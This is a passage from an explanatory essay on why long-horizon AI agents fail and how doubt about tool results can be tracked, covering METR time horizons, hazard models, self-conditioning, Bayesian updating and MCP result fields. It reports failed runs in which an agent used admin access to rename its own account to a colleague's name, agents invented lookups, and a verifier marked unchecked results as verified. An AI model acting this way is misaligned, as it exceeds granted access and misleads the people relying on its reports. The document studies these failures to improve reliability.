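One way around this problem is to measure a task by how long it takes a person. The research organisation METR does this for a suite of mostly software tasks. It reports an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time at which the agent's predicted success rate falls to 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter time at which the predicted rate is 80%.

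Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard in these data is constant. For each minute a human would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, given that it hasn't failed yet. This is the first row of the table with minutes in place of steps. Success then falls exponentially, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50% time horizon T is the agent's half-life:

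S(t) = 0.5^(t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This account would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both. Ord took the account's fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

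The account has one free parameter, so two horizons are enough to test it. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every agent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough given the noise. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. All of these ratios are below 0.32, which would not be expected from noise alone.

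Claude Opus 4.5 was further from the constant-hazard prediction. On METR's original task suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant hazard would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he writes that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their hazard falls during a task. The evidence comes from fitting a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), whose hazard is constant when κ = 1 and falls over time when κ is below 1. The best models had κ between 0.6 and 0.9, which implies horizon ratios of 0.15 to 0.28, since the ratio is 0.32^(1/κ).

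This revision is bad news for anyone who needs reliable agents, because agents do worse on short tasks than a half-life would predict, though they do better on very long ones. If the hazard were constant, Claude Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be 1/69 of its 50% horizon, or about 4 minutes. On the type of curve METR uses, drawn through the two published horizons, it would be about 7 seconds. The difference shows how much the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. Neither figure is a measurement, and METR warns in its paper that its data are too limited for confident estimates even at 95%.

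### Hard tasks can look like a falling hazard

The curve compares different tasks, some short and some long, so its falling hazard doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Nobody has observed the hazard falling within any of these tasks. Ord himself noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average over all tasks will appear to have a falling hazard even if each task has a constant one.

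Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with an error chance of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with a chance of 1.9%. Errors are never repaired, and the average chance is still 1%. After 100 steps, 90% of runs on the easy tasks are clean, but only 15% of those on the hard tasks are. Overall, 53% of runs are clean, well above the 36.6% in the uniform model.

Of the runs that are still clean, 86% are now on easy tasks. The average hazard among clean runs has fallen from 1% at the start to about 0.35%, although no task has become safer. The clean share falls to 80% after about 25 steps and to 50% after about 115, so the horizon ratio is 0.21 instead of 0.32. A wider spread of difficulty lowers the ratio further.

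Repair bends the curve in the same direction. With a 1% chance of error and a 0.5% chance of repair per step on every task, the two horizons are 24 and 92 steps, a ratio of 0.26. A low ratio is therefore good evidence against a model with no repair and the same constant hazard for all tasks, but we can't tell from the ratio alone which of those assumptions is wrong.

In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would succeed on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which last eight half-lives, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that humans may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the data mix people of different ability.

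METR fits its data with the curve S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, so its ratio to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β), which depends only on the slope β. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that whenever β is 1 or less, which means a ratio of 0.25 or less, a mixture of tasks can produce this curve exactly, whether the tasks' hazards are all constant or all rising, so more data of the same kind wouldn't show how the hazard changes within a task.

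Zhao's fits also show that the ratio varies more between versions of the suite than the Opus 4.5 figure suggests. In the older release of METR's data, 15 of 32 models had a slope above 1, and the slopes for o3 and GPT-5 imply ratios of 0.27 and 0.29, close to Ord's 0.32. In the newer release, 19 of 20 models had a ratio of 0.25 or below. Part of the apparent change in hazard may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

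Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the curve doesn't. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, an agent will tend to pass every attempt at some tasks and fail every attempt at others. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

The same idea can be used to test whether the hazard changes within a task. If a run succeeds with probability p, two independent runs of the same task both succeed with probability p². When the hazard is constant, p² is also the probability that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two runs of the same task are both clean after 100 steps with probability 0.42, the same as for a single run after 200 steps. If the hazard rises during a task, doubling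 the length lowers the chance of success more than requiring a second successful run does, so p² will match the success rate on a task less than twice as long. If the hazard falls, the matching task will be more than twice as long.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence in the main analyses that any model's hazard falls within a task. In the older release, the 95% intervals for the five strongest models all indicated a rising hazard. In the newer release, this held for three of the five models with suitable data, and for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

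That is weak support for a rising hazard. It depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that repeated runs fail independently and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. Zhao notes that the pattern would also appear if tasks got harder for agents faster than they got longer for humans. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding. Its argument about what horizon curves can't show is much stronger, because it follows from known mathematics.

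### Planting errors in the history

Errors also cluster within runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a step is 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Earlier errors may cause later ones, but differences in task difficulty could produce the same pattern. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being wrong in nine runs out of ten, and a 50% chance in the tenth, where the task is too hard for the agent. Across all the runs, a step would be wrong 3.6% of the time after a right step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one, about 12 times as often, even though no step affects the next.

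Telling the two explanations apart requires keeping the task the same and changing only the errors in the agent's history. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs no planning or knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in it. Each turn, it gets one word, adds that word's number to a running total, and reports the result. Larger models made almost no errors on the first turn, but the best of the seven models in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If the error rate were constant, that would mean at most about 95.5% accuracy per turn.

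The error rate rose as the conversation went on, though. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the total changed by the right amount, even when the previous total was already wrong, so an inherited error didn't count against a later turn.

Models may get worse over a long chain because their context gets longer, whatever is in it, or because it contains their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy with an error-free history had to come from length. Because the history stayed the same length, any further loss as the share of errors rose had to come from the errors.

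The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, even when every earlier answer was correct. Their accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Length affected larger models less. Three with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

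The proposed explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after a page of wrong sums, the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. On this view, the ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt also lets it learn from its own mistakes as if they were good examples, which would explain why making the model larger doesn't help.

However, when Sinha and colleagues tested reasoning models (Qwen3 in thinking mode), accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of how many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Ordinary models told to reason step by step still became less accurate when the history contained more errors. Asking a model to check its answers didn't fully remove this effect, but deleting the earlier turns from the context reduced it.

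How well this result applies to agents depends on why the thinking models were immune. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to get the task right instead of continuing the text. They also note that the thinking from earlier turns was no longer in the context, and that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. If these last two observations explain the immunity, the models resisted their past errors by ignoring them. That works when everything needed for the right answer is still available, as the dictionary and the list of words were here. An agent that read half a file 40 steps ago can't ignore its notes and recompute the total, because the missing rows were never in its context.

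The errors were planted only in the model's own answers, while the dictionary, which serves as the tool, was always right. The experiment therefore shows that past mistakes can cause new ones in models without thinking, but not how a false tool result affects the error rate of later steps. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on three more realistic agent benchmarks (ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop), so the effect isn't confined to sums.

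Thinking also reduced the basic error rate. A separate test measured how many numbers each model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without step-by-step reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond six. GPT-5 with thinking reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. Under the constant-error formula, this is about one error in 10,000 additions for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4. These models are from 2025, and adding numbers is far easier than most of what agents do.

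### Correct work on a wrong state

An early error can also spread through later steps that are themselves correct. If an agent correctly calculates a ten per cent commission on a false total of 32,000 dollars, the commission will still be wrong. This differs from self-conditioning, in which an early error makes the agent more likely to make new ones.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to count such cases in *LongDS-Bench*. They turned public data-analysis notebooks from the website Kaggle into 68 long tasks with 2,225 requests in total. An agent works through about 33 requests per task in one session, and its variables and tables persist from one request to the next. The agent might have to change a filter, try a different cutoff just once, or go back to scores from 12 requests earlier. On average, the chain of dependence reaches back 11 requests.

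The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 32%. Accuracy dropped by almost 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last. Xu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by cause. In a "cascade error", the model did the current request's work correctly but relied on a wrong intermediate result from earlier. Two other causes were using the wrong version of the analysis and forgetting earlier information. Together, the three causes accounted for between 52% of failures (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6), and cascade errors were the most common of the three.

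Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assigned the labels, which agreed reasonably well with a human audit (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But a label of this kind is a judgment that the answer would have been right if the earlier result had been right. Nobody tested this directly by rerunning the requests with the earlier result corrected.

The 47-point drop, too, is only partly due to spreading errors, because later requests are harder in themselves. They depend on more earlier requests and more often require the agent to return to or combine earlier versions. Accuracy fell steadily from requests that set up an analysis to those that updated it, varied it or rolled it back. The problem of hard tasks therefore also arises within a single run.

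Agents also did less checking later in a task, taking about four fewer steps per request than early on. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents were relying on tables they had already built. In the repair model, r would be falling while the number of errors to repair was growing.

In one experiment, researchers intervened by wiping the agent's code environment once during the task, so that it had to rebuild its tables from the conversation. Tasks that went well without a reset (over 70% correct on the remaining requests) went much worse with one, while tasks that went badly without a reset improved slightly. This is what one would expect if the reset removed useful work from good runs and errors from bad ones. However, the researchers grouped the tasks by their scores in the run without a reset. Some high and low scores were due to luck, so a second run would have moved both groups towards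 the middle even without a reset. That could explain the small gain in the bad runs, but it is hard to explain the large loss in the good ones that way.

### Where errors enter in failed runs

A run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm, shows how one odd decision can affect the rest of a task. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the agent had copied nothing and its account was still renamed.

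*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run as an example throughout. Each decision to wait for a reply made sense only because the agent believed that it had asked Alex, and no reply was going to come. Two of the results the agent received showed that something was wrong, but it acted on neither.

To see how typical this is, Wang and colleagues studied 95 other failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, a public collection of failures by teams of agents answering research questions. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, how the error spread, and whether anything along the way contradicted it. In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. The visible failure typically came 5.5 steps later, or about two thirds of the run.

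The most common first error, in 42% of runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a lookup it had never performed. Only 11% began with an agent misreading or dropping a tool result, but those errors took longest to surface, with a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for made-up information. Only ten runs began this way, so the difference could be due to chance.

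In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on that evidence. In 41 runs an agent had it in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms it was checking as verified. This resembles the Qwen reasoning traces that mentioned a conflict and then gave the corrupted number.

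One instance of Claude annotated each run, following a written protocol. Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well its records agree with a human's, but they did compare the origins it identified with the "decisive" steps that human annotators had already marked in the Who&When runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. Claude's origin was earlier in 37 of the 88 runs and later in 11. Some of this difference arises because the protocol asked for the earliest fault, while the human labels mark the step whose correction would have saved the run. Asking for the earliest fault also partly explains the early median.

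The 88% also doesn't measure how often agents ignore contradicting evidence in general, because the sample includes only failed runs. It excludes any run in which an agent noticed the contradiction, fixed the error and succeeded. Some of the failures also had causes besides an early error. In 16 of the runs, the program that ran the agents produced the final answer itself, usually after a content filter had stopped the lead agent, so even a team that was about to recover would have failed.

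An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs. The teams responded in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had led to the trouble, so the agents ended up in the same loop by a different route. The annotator judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated it.

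## How can doubt about a tool result be represented?

The agent that waited 81 turns for a reply from Alex kept acting on its belief after two tool results had shown that something was wrong. To revise a belief by the right amount, an agent needs one number for how strongly it held the belief and another for how much it can trust the new result, which it can combine using Bayes' rule.

### A tool as an imperfect sensor

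Suppose an agent is choosing between two answers and gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. It calls a tool, which returns B. If the tool is right 95% of the time, it returns B in 95% of the cases where B is true and in 5% of the cases where A is true. Bayes' rule multiplies each answer's earlier probability by the chance that the tool would then return B, and divides by the total:

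P(B | tool returns B) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 = 0.83.

If the tool is right only 70% of the time, the same calculation gives B a probability of 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 0.37. The agent should take B more seriously than before but still answer A.

Several results are easier to combine using odds, the probability of B divided by the probability of A. Each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the chance of that result if B is true divided by its chance if A is true. When a tool that is right 70% of the time returns B, the ratio is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3.

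| What the agent has received | Odds of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| B from a 70% tool | 1/4 × 7/3 = 7/12 | 0.37 |
| B from two independent 70% tools | 7/12 × 7/3 = 49/36 | 0.58 |
| B from a 70% tool, then a cached copy of that result | 7/12 × 1 = 7/12 | 0.37 |
| B from a 95% tool | 1/4 × 19 = 19/4 | 0.83 |

The cached copy adds no evidence because the cache would return B whether or not B is true. Many repeated calls fall between a copy and an independent source. If the second call has a 50% chance of hitting the cache, it returns B with probability 0.85 when B is true and 0.65 when A is true, and the agent's belief in B rises only to 0.43.

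The likelihood ratio can depend on how a tool's errors are distributed as well as on how often it is right. Suppose the 70% tool is equally likely to return any of ten wrong answers. It would then return B in only 3% of the cases where A is true, and a single result of B would raise the probability of B to 0.85. A result from a tool whose errors are spread over many answers is much stronger evidence than one from an equally reliable tool that keeps returning the same plausible wrong answer.

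The same arithmetic shows why silent faults are hard to detect. The absence of an error message is evidence of success only to the extent that a fault would have produced one. Suppose the probability that the agent read all of the revenue file is 0.9, and the rows arrive without an error message. If half of all truncated reads produced an error, its absence would raise the probability of a full read to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) = 0.95. But if truncated reads never produce an error, its absence is equally likely after a full read and a truncated one, so the probability stays at 0.9.

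### Beliefs about hidden facts

An agent usually depends on many facts that it can't see directly, and some of them change while it works. The standard model for this situation is a partially observable decision process. The outside world has a hidden state s, the agent takes an action a, and it receives an observation o that depends on the state. The agent keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden state, and updates it after each action:

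b_new(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum accounts for how the world may have changed since the last update. The first factor applies Bayes' rule again, giving more weight to states in which the observation was likely. Finally, the agent rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

For example, an agent might be 95% sure after a search that a flight has one seat left. If there is a 2% chance per step that somebody takes the seat, and nobody returns one, the agent's confidence should fall to 0.95 × 0.98^10 ≈ 0.78 after ten steps. The agent's context still contains the line "1 seat available", so nothing in the text shows that the result has become less reliable.

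A belief state also records which conclusions share a doubt. The revenue total and the commission calculated from it both depend on whether the file was complete. If that is the only doubt, the chance that both are right is 0.9. An agent that assigned 0.9 to each figure separately and multiplied the two would wrongly get 0.81.

Oh and colleagues compare the problem of uncertainty in agents to belief tracking of this kind, but exact updating is infeasible for free text. One obstacle is the number of states, since twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations and a hundred have more than 10^30. The larger obstacle is specifying P(o | s′, a), the probability that the tool would return exactly this text in each possible state of the world. Nobody can do that for a search page, because the same fact could be worded in countless ways.

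A language model can assign a probability to a tool result, as it can to any text, but that probability may not be a reliable measure of doubt about the result. Oh and colleagues examined such probabilities for user messages in τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark in which another LLM plays the customer. The probabilities that the agent's model gave to these messages differed greatly from those given by the model that wrote them. They expect that tool results could cause a similar problem, but they didn't test those.

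### Adding the tool's doubt to the model's

If an agent can't track everything, it can still ask how much doubt one tool call adds to one answer. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, work this out with entropy. Let x be the user's prompt, a the tool call, z the tool result and y the final answer. Their model of a run is

p(y, z, a | x) = p(a | x) × p(z | a) × p(y | z, x).

The LLM writes a call from the prompt, the tool returns a result that depends on the call, and the LLM writes an answer from the result and the prompt. The last factor, the probability of the answer, is simplified by leaving out the call. In a *ReAct* loop, the call stays in the context, and an agent might need it to notice that a result doesn't match the request.

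The entropy of the whole run is the sum of the entropies of these three choices. It is also the entropy of the answer plus any doubt about the call and the result that would remain after seeing the answer. Setting the two equal gives

H(y | x) = H(y | z, x) + H(z | a) + H(a | x) − H(z | a, x, y) − H(a | x, y).

The subtracted terms remove variation that makes no difference to the answer. Suppose a diagnostic classifier returns "healthy" with probability 0.5, "mild" with 0.25 and "severe" with 0.25, and the user only wants to know whether to see a specialist, which is "yes" for both "mild" and "severe". The LLM always makes the same tool call and reads the label correctly, so the only doubt is the classifier's 1.5 bits. If the answer is "no", the label must have been "healthy", but a "yes" leaves 1 bit of doubt between "mild" and "severe". Since half of the answers are "yes", the formula subtracts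 0.5 bits. The result is 1 bit, which is correct for an answer that is equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

The subtracted terms are very hard to calculate in general because they involve all the calls and answers the LLM might have written. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy therefore propose a shortcut for cases where two conditions hold. First, the answer depends so closely on the tool result that either one reveals the other, which makes H(z | a, x, y) close to zero. Second, the prompt already contains everything needed to write the call, so knowing the answer hardly helps to predict it. H(a | x) and H(a | x, y) then roughly cancel, leaving

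H(y | x) ≈ H(y | z, x) + H(z | a).

The shortcut adds the doubt in the LLM's answer to the doubt in the tool. In the specialist example it gives 1.5 bits, which is half a bit too high because two different labels lead to the same answer. The shortcut would have been exact if the user had asked for the diagnosis itself.

To test it, they turned two well-known datasets into 150 questions each. A typical flower question gives the flower's measurements and asks which of two collectors would want it, given the species each is looking for. The diabetes questions describe a patient and ask which treatment is appropriate. They replaced the species names with codes so that the models would have to rely on the tool. The tool was a simulated classifier that gave the correct class a high probability for half the items and picked a class at random for the rest.

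They estimated the LLM's doubt by sampling ten answers and measuring their semantic entropy, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5, and 1 is perfect.

| Task and model | Shortcut | Tool entropy alone | Answer entropy alone | Full formula |
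|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, Llama-3-8B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Flowers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.752 | 0.692 | 0.642 | 0.640 |
| Flowers, Mistral-7B | 0.786 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.712 |
| Diabetes, Llama-3-8B | 0.791 | 0.642 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
| Diabetes, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.515 | 0.656 |
| Diabetes, Mistral-7B | 0.782 | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.671 |
| Retrieval, Llama-3-8B | 0.648 | 0.629 | 0.570 | not tested |
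| Retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.675 | 0.635 | 0.662 | not tested |
| Retrieval, Mistral-7B | 0.668 | 0.667 | 0.502 | not tested |

The LLM's own doubt was a poor predictor of whether the answer was right, often not much better than chance. This makes sense because a model that repeats a tool's wrong label will repeat it in every sample. Including the tool's entropy made the biggest difference. Also including the answer's entropy raised AUROC a lot for Llama-3 on diabetes, but by 0.06 or less in the other cases, and by only 0.001 in two of them. The flower and diabetes scores come from 120 questions per model. With that few questions, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the smaller gains could be noise, although the direction was the same in every case.

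The full formula did worse than its approximation because the researchers had to estimate the subtracted terms with a small neural network trained on samples from 30 questions.

The retrieval task used 150 yes-or-no questions and a collection of Wikipedia passages that contained the right passage for only half of them. The system took the five passages most similar to the question, turned their similarity scores into probabilities, and used these to draw one passage. Gains were smaller on this task. For Mistral, the best score (0.711) came from the entropy of the answer's exact wording, without the tool. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy suggest that the models could already answer some questions without retrieval, and that others required more reasoning than copying a label.

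The main limit of this approach is that it assumes the tool's own uncertainty is known. In the flower and diabetes tests, the researchers had built the classifier and knew its probabilities, but a file reader or a database doesn't provide any. The retrieval test used similarity scores as a substitute. These measure whether one passage stands out as relevant, and a false passage can stand out as much as a true one.

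The method would report no uncertainty for the truncated revenue file because both entropies are zero when every run gives the same wrong total.

The method also covers only one round of calling a tool and answering. When an agent has several tools to choose from, choosing which one to call can add doubt that no longer cancels out. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy expect the shortcut to get worse over many rounds as early errors accumulate.

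### What should a tool return?

Suppose an agent asks when a parcel will arrive. The tool could return the same information in several forms.

| Format | Example | What a later step can do | What a later step can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare value | Tuesday | Use the value | Tell a firm result from a weak one |
| Value with labels | Tuesday; carrier's tracking page; updated 6 hours ago; medium reliability | Notice old data and repeated sources | Calculate with "medium" |
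| Set of candidates | Tuesday or Wednesday, 90% coverage | See that the question is still open | Tell which day is more likely |
| Distribution | Tuesday 0.75, Wednesday 0.20, Friday 0.05 | Apply Bayes' rule and weigh costs | Tell whether two results share a source |

Of the four representations, a distribution gives the most detail about the answer, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. If two tools read the same tracking page, they would return the same distribution, and an agent that combined the results as independent evidence would become too sure of Tuesday. A source label prevents this error, so a good format would include both the distribution and the label.

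Labels are easy to add, but they only help if something acts on them. Marking every search result as unreliable barely reduced how often Yang and colleagues' agents adopted the results. Labels are also easily lost. Lin and colleagues point out that a low-confidence guess stored in an agent's memory can later be retrieved as a fact unless its confidence is stored with it. Anything calculated from the guess needs the label too, such as a commission based on a doubtful total.

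A set of candidates is a reasonable compromise when nobody trusts the exact probabilities. The usual way to build one, conformal prediction, uses past cases with known answers to choose a threshold. Suppose a developer records the probability the tool gave to the correct day for each of 99 past parcels. To cover the right answer at least 90% of the time, the developer subtracts each probability from one and takes the 90th smallest result. If that is 0.85, the set includes every day with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. For the parcel above, the set contains Tuesday and Wednesday.

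Lin and colleagues describe KnowNo, a robot planning system that uses such sets to decide when to ask for help. The robot carries out an action if it is the only one left in the set, and asks a person if several remain.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so the sets could be right 99% of the time for ordinary parcels and 50% of the time for those held at customs. The guarantee also assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix. That assumption is doubtful in a long run, where each call depends on what happened before. Sets are also awkward to combine. If two tools each return a 90% set, the right day is guaranteed to be in both only 80% of the time.

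A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. A tool that was right in 7 of 10 tests and one that was right in 700 of 1,000 would both get 0.7. Oh and colleagues say their own framework may not suit agents with unreliable observations, and suggest subjective logic, among other methods, for representing trust and ignorance separately. In its usual form, subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. For the tool tested 10 times, these would be 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. For the tool tested 1,000 times, they would be 0.699, 0.299 and 0.002.

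### What the Model Context Protocol has room for

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools, has no field for confidence. Such a field would let tools from different developers report doubt in the same way. MCP's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, lets a tool return text, images and other content, structured data, and an error flag, isError. GenMCP, a software library whose types come from the official schema, lists only two further fields, one for metadata and one called resultType.

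The protocol separates two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself failed, for instance because it named an unknown tool or the server broke down. A tool execution error means the tool received the request but couldn't complete it, perhaps because an API failed or a date was in the wrong format. The tool reports this error in an ordinary result with isError set to true.

The program running the agent should pass execution errors to the model so that the model can correct itself. Passing on protocol errors is optional, and the Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers, describes them as responses "the model never sees". The model may therefore not learn of some faults even when they produce an explicit error.

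Silent faults get through with the flag set to false. Other parts of a result are easy to misread too:

- The resultType is "complete" when the exchange is finished and "input_required" when the tool needs more information. It has nothing to do with whether the data are complete, so a result with half the revenue file would be marked "complete". The specification's own example of a failed call has this value as well.
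- Content can have a priority between 0 and 1. It looks like a confidence score, but an older copy of the schema in the code repository of the programming language Go defines it as how important the data are, with 1 for effectively required and 0 for entirely optional.
- A tool can publish an output schema, which its structured results must follow. Checking a result against it catches a missing field or a word in place of a number. A wrong temperature passes if it is a number, and so does half a table if its rows are well formed.

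The protocol does support some of the labels in the table above. Content can include the time it was last modified, and a file or web resource comes with its address. Developers can also add their own fields, since the Model Context Protocol (2026) now allows structured data to be any value in JSON, a common text format for data. A file reader could return the number of rows delivered next to the number in the file, and a schema could require both fields. A line of code could then catch a truncated read that would otherwise go unnoticed. This seems to be the most useful change a tool's developer could make for the effort, because it doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability.

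A confidence field would be harder to use. Without a shared definition, 0.7 might be a tested probability from one tool and a similarity score from another. The tool would also be rating its own output, so a file reader that stopped halfway without detecting the error would report high confidence. The specification already requires programs to treat a server's descriptions of how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server, and the same caution makes sense for confidence scores.

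### Leaving the arithmetic to a controller

*Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the controller, the program that coordinates an agent's models and tools, should hold the beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. Only the controller has to reason this way. The LLMs and tools can stay as they are, and the controller treats their messages like readings from noisy sensors. Lin and colleagues overstate what the proposal requires when they summarize it as one in which every component reports a posterior, meaning its belief after seeing the evidence, and a coordinating layer combines them.

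This avoids the free-text problem by tracking much less than the state of the world. In the paper's main example, several agents write and check a piece of code, and the controller tracks only whether the code will pass all its tests. A model trained on past tasks estimates the chance of passing from a message, so the controller doesn't need to know how likely each possible message is.

Suppose 60% of past code passed, but 80% passed when the safety checker sent a message like the current one. The controller divides each estimate by the corresponding base rate, which gives 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 for passing and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for failing. It then multiplies its current probabilities of passing and failing by these factors and rescales them to sum to 1. If its current probability of passing is 0.6, the result is 0.8, which matches the past pass rate for code with such messages.

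Dividing by the base rate matters whenever components pass on posteriors. Two agents that have learned nothing about the code would both report the base rate of 0.6. Without this division, a controller that multiplied their reports would get 0.36 for passing and 0.16 for failing, which rescales to a 69% chance of passing. Its confidence would have risen from 60% to 69% without any evidence.

The update also has a reliability weight α for each source:

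new belief(y) ∝ old belief(y) × P(message | y)^α.

A weight below 1 weakens the evidence from a source that is noisy or tends to repeat itself, and the controller can adjust it as outcomes come in. With α = 0.5, the 70% tool from the first example raises B from 0.20 to 0.28 instead of 0.37. A second result for B raises it to 0.37, which is right if that result was a copy of the first. If it was independent, B should be at 0.58. One fixed weight per source can't be right in both cases, because dependence can differ between pairs of results from the same source. Papamarkou and colleagues mention better options, such as modelling the errors that sources share, and list the general problem as open.

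They argue for putting this outside the LLM because a model's word-by-word probabilities describe its next words, not how likely the task is to succeed. A model can be sure of its wording and unsure of the fact, or the reverse. They also cite evidence that LLMs often break consistency conditions that Bayesian updating should satisfy. One such condition is that a belief shouldn't be expected to drift in a predictable direction before new evidence arrives.

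Papamarkou and colleagues accept that agents do well on short, low-stakes tasks with prompting alone, and that there is little evidence that a lack of explicit probabilities is what limits them. They expect explicit probabilities to help in longer tasks with more tools, where doubts accumulate and sources overlap. Other frameworks, such as reinforcement learning, can also handle uncertainty without an explicit belief state, but Papamarkou and colleagues argue that explicit beliefs make it easier to judge whether another tool call would reveal enough to be worth making.

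None of this has been tried in a complete agent. The paper reports no experiment, and its examples are sketches. Lin and colleagues treat the proposal as a position rather than an established result because no agent system in their survey implements it. The lack of implementations isn't strong evidence against the proposal, since the preprint is from May 2026 and the survey from August, but it means nobody knows whether the gains would justify the extra work.

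A more basic difficulty is that Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the listed hypotheses. In the paper's second example, a controller looking for the cause of an outage considers a memory leak, a timing bug and an external API change. If the real cause is a full disk, its probability starts at zero and stays there whatever the tools return. Similarly, if the controller considers only which revenue total is right, no evidence can raise the probability that the file was truncated. Its hypotheses must also include "the tool returned only part of the data".

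## Where do the probabilities come from, and can they be trusted?

The calculations above used assumed accuracies of 70% and 95% for a tool. In practice, somebody has to estimate these figures, and a developer can do so from the tool's past results. The model that uses the tool also provides several signals of confidence, but they mostly measure something other than the tool's accuracy.

### Auditing past calls

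Suppose a developer checks 50 past calls to a database tool against the underlying records and finds 47 correct results. The usual way to describe what this shows about the tool's reliability is a beta distribution. Starting from a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, c correct and w wrong results give Beta(c + 1, w + 1), with mean

(c + 1) / (c + w + 2).

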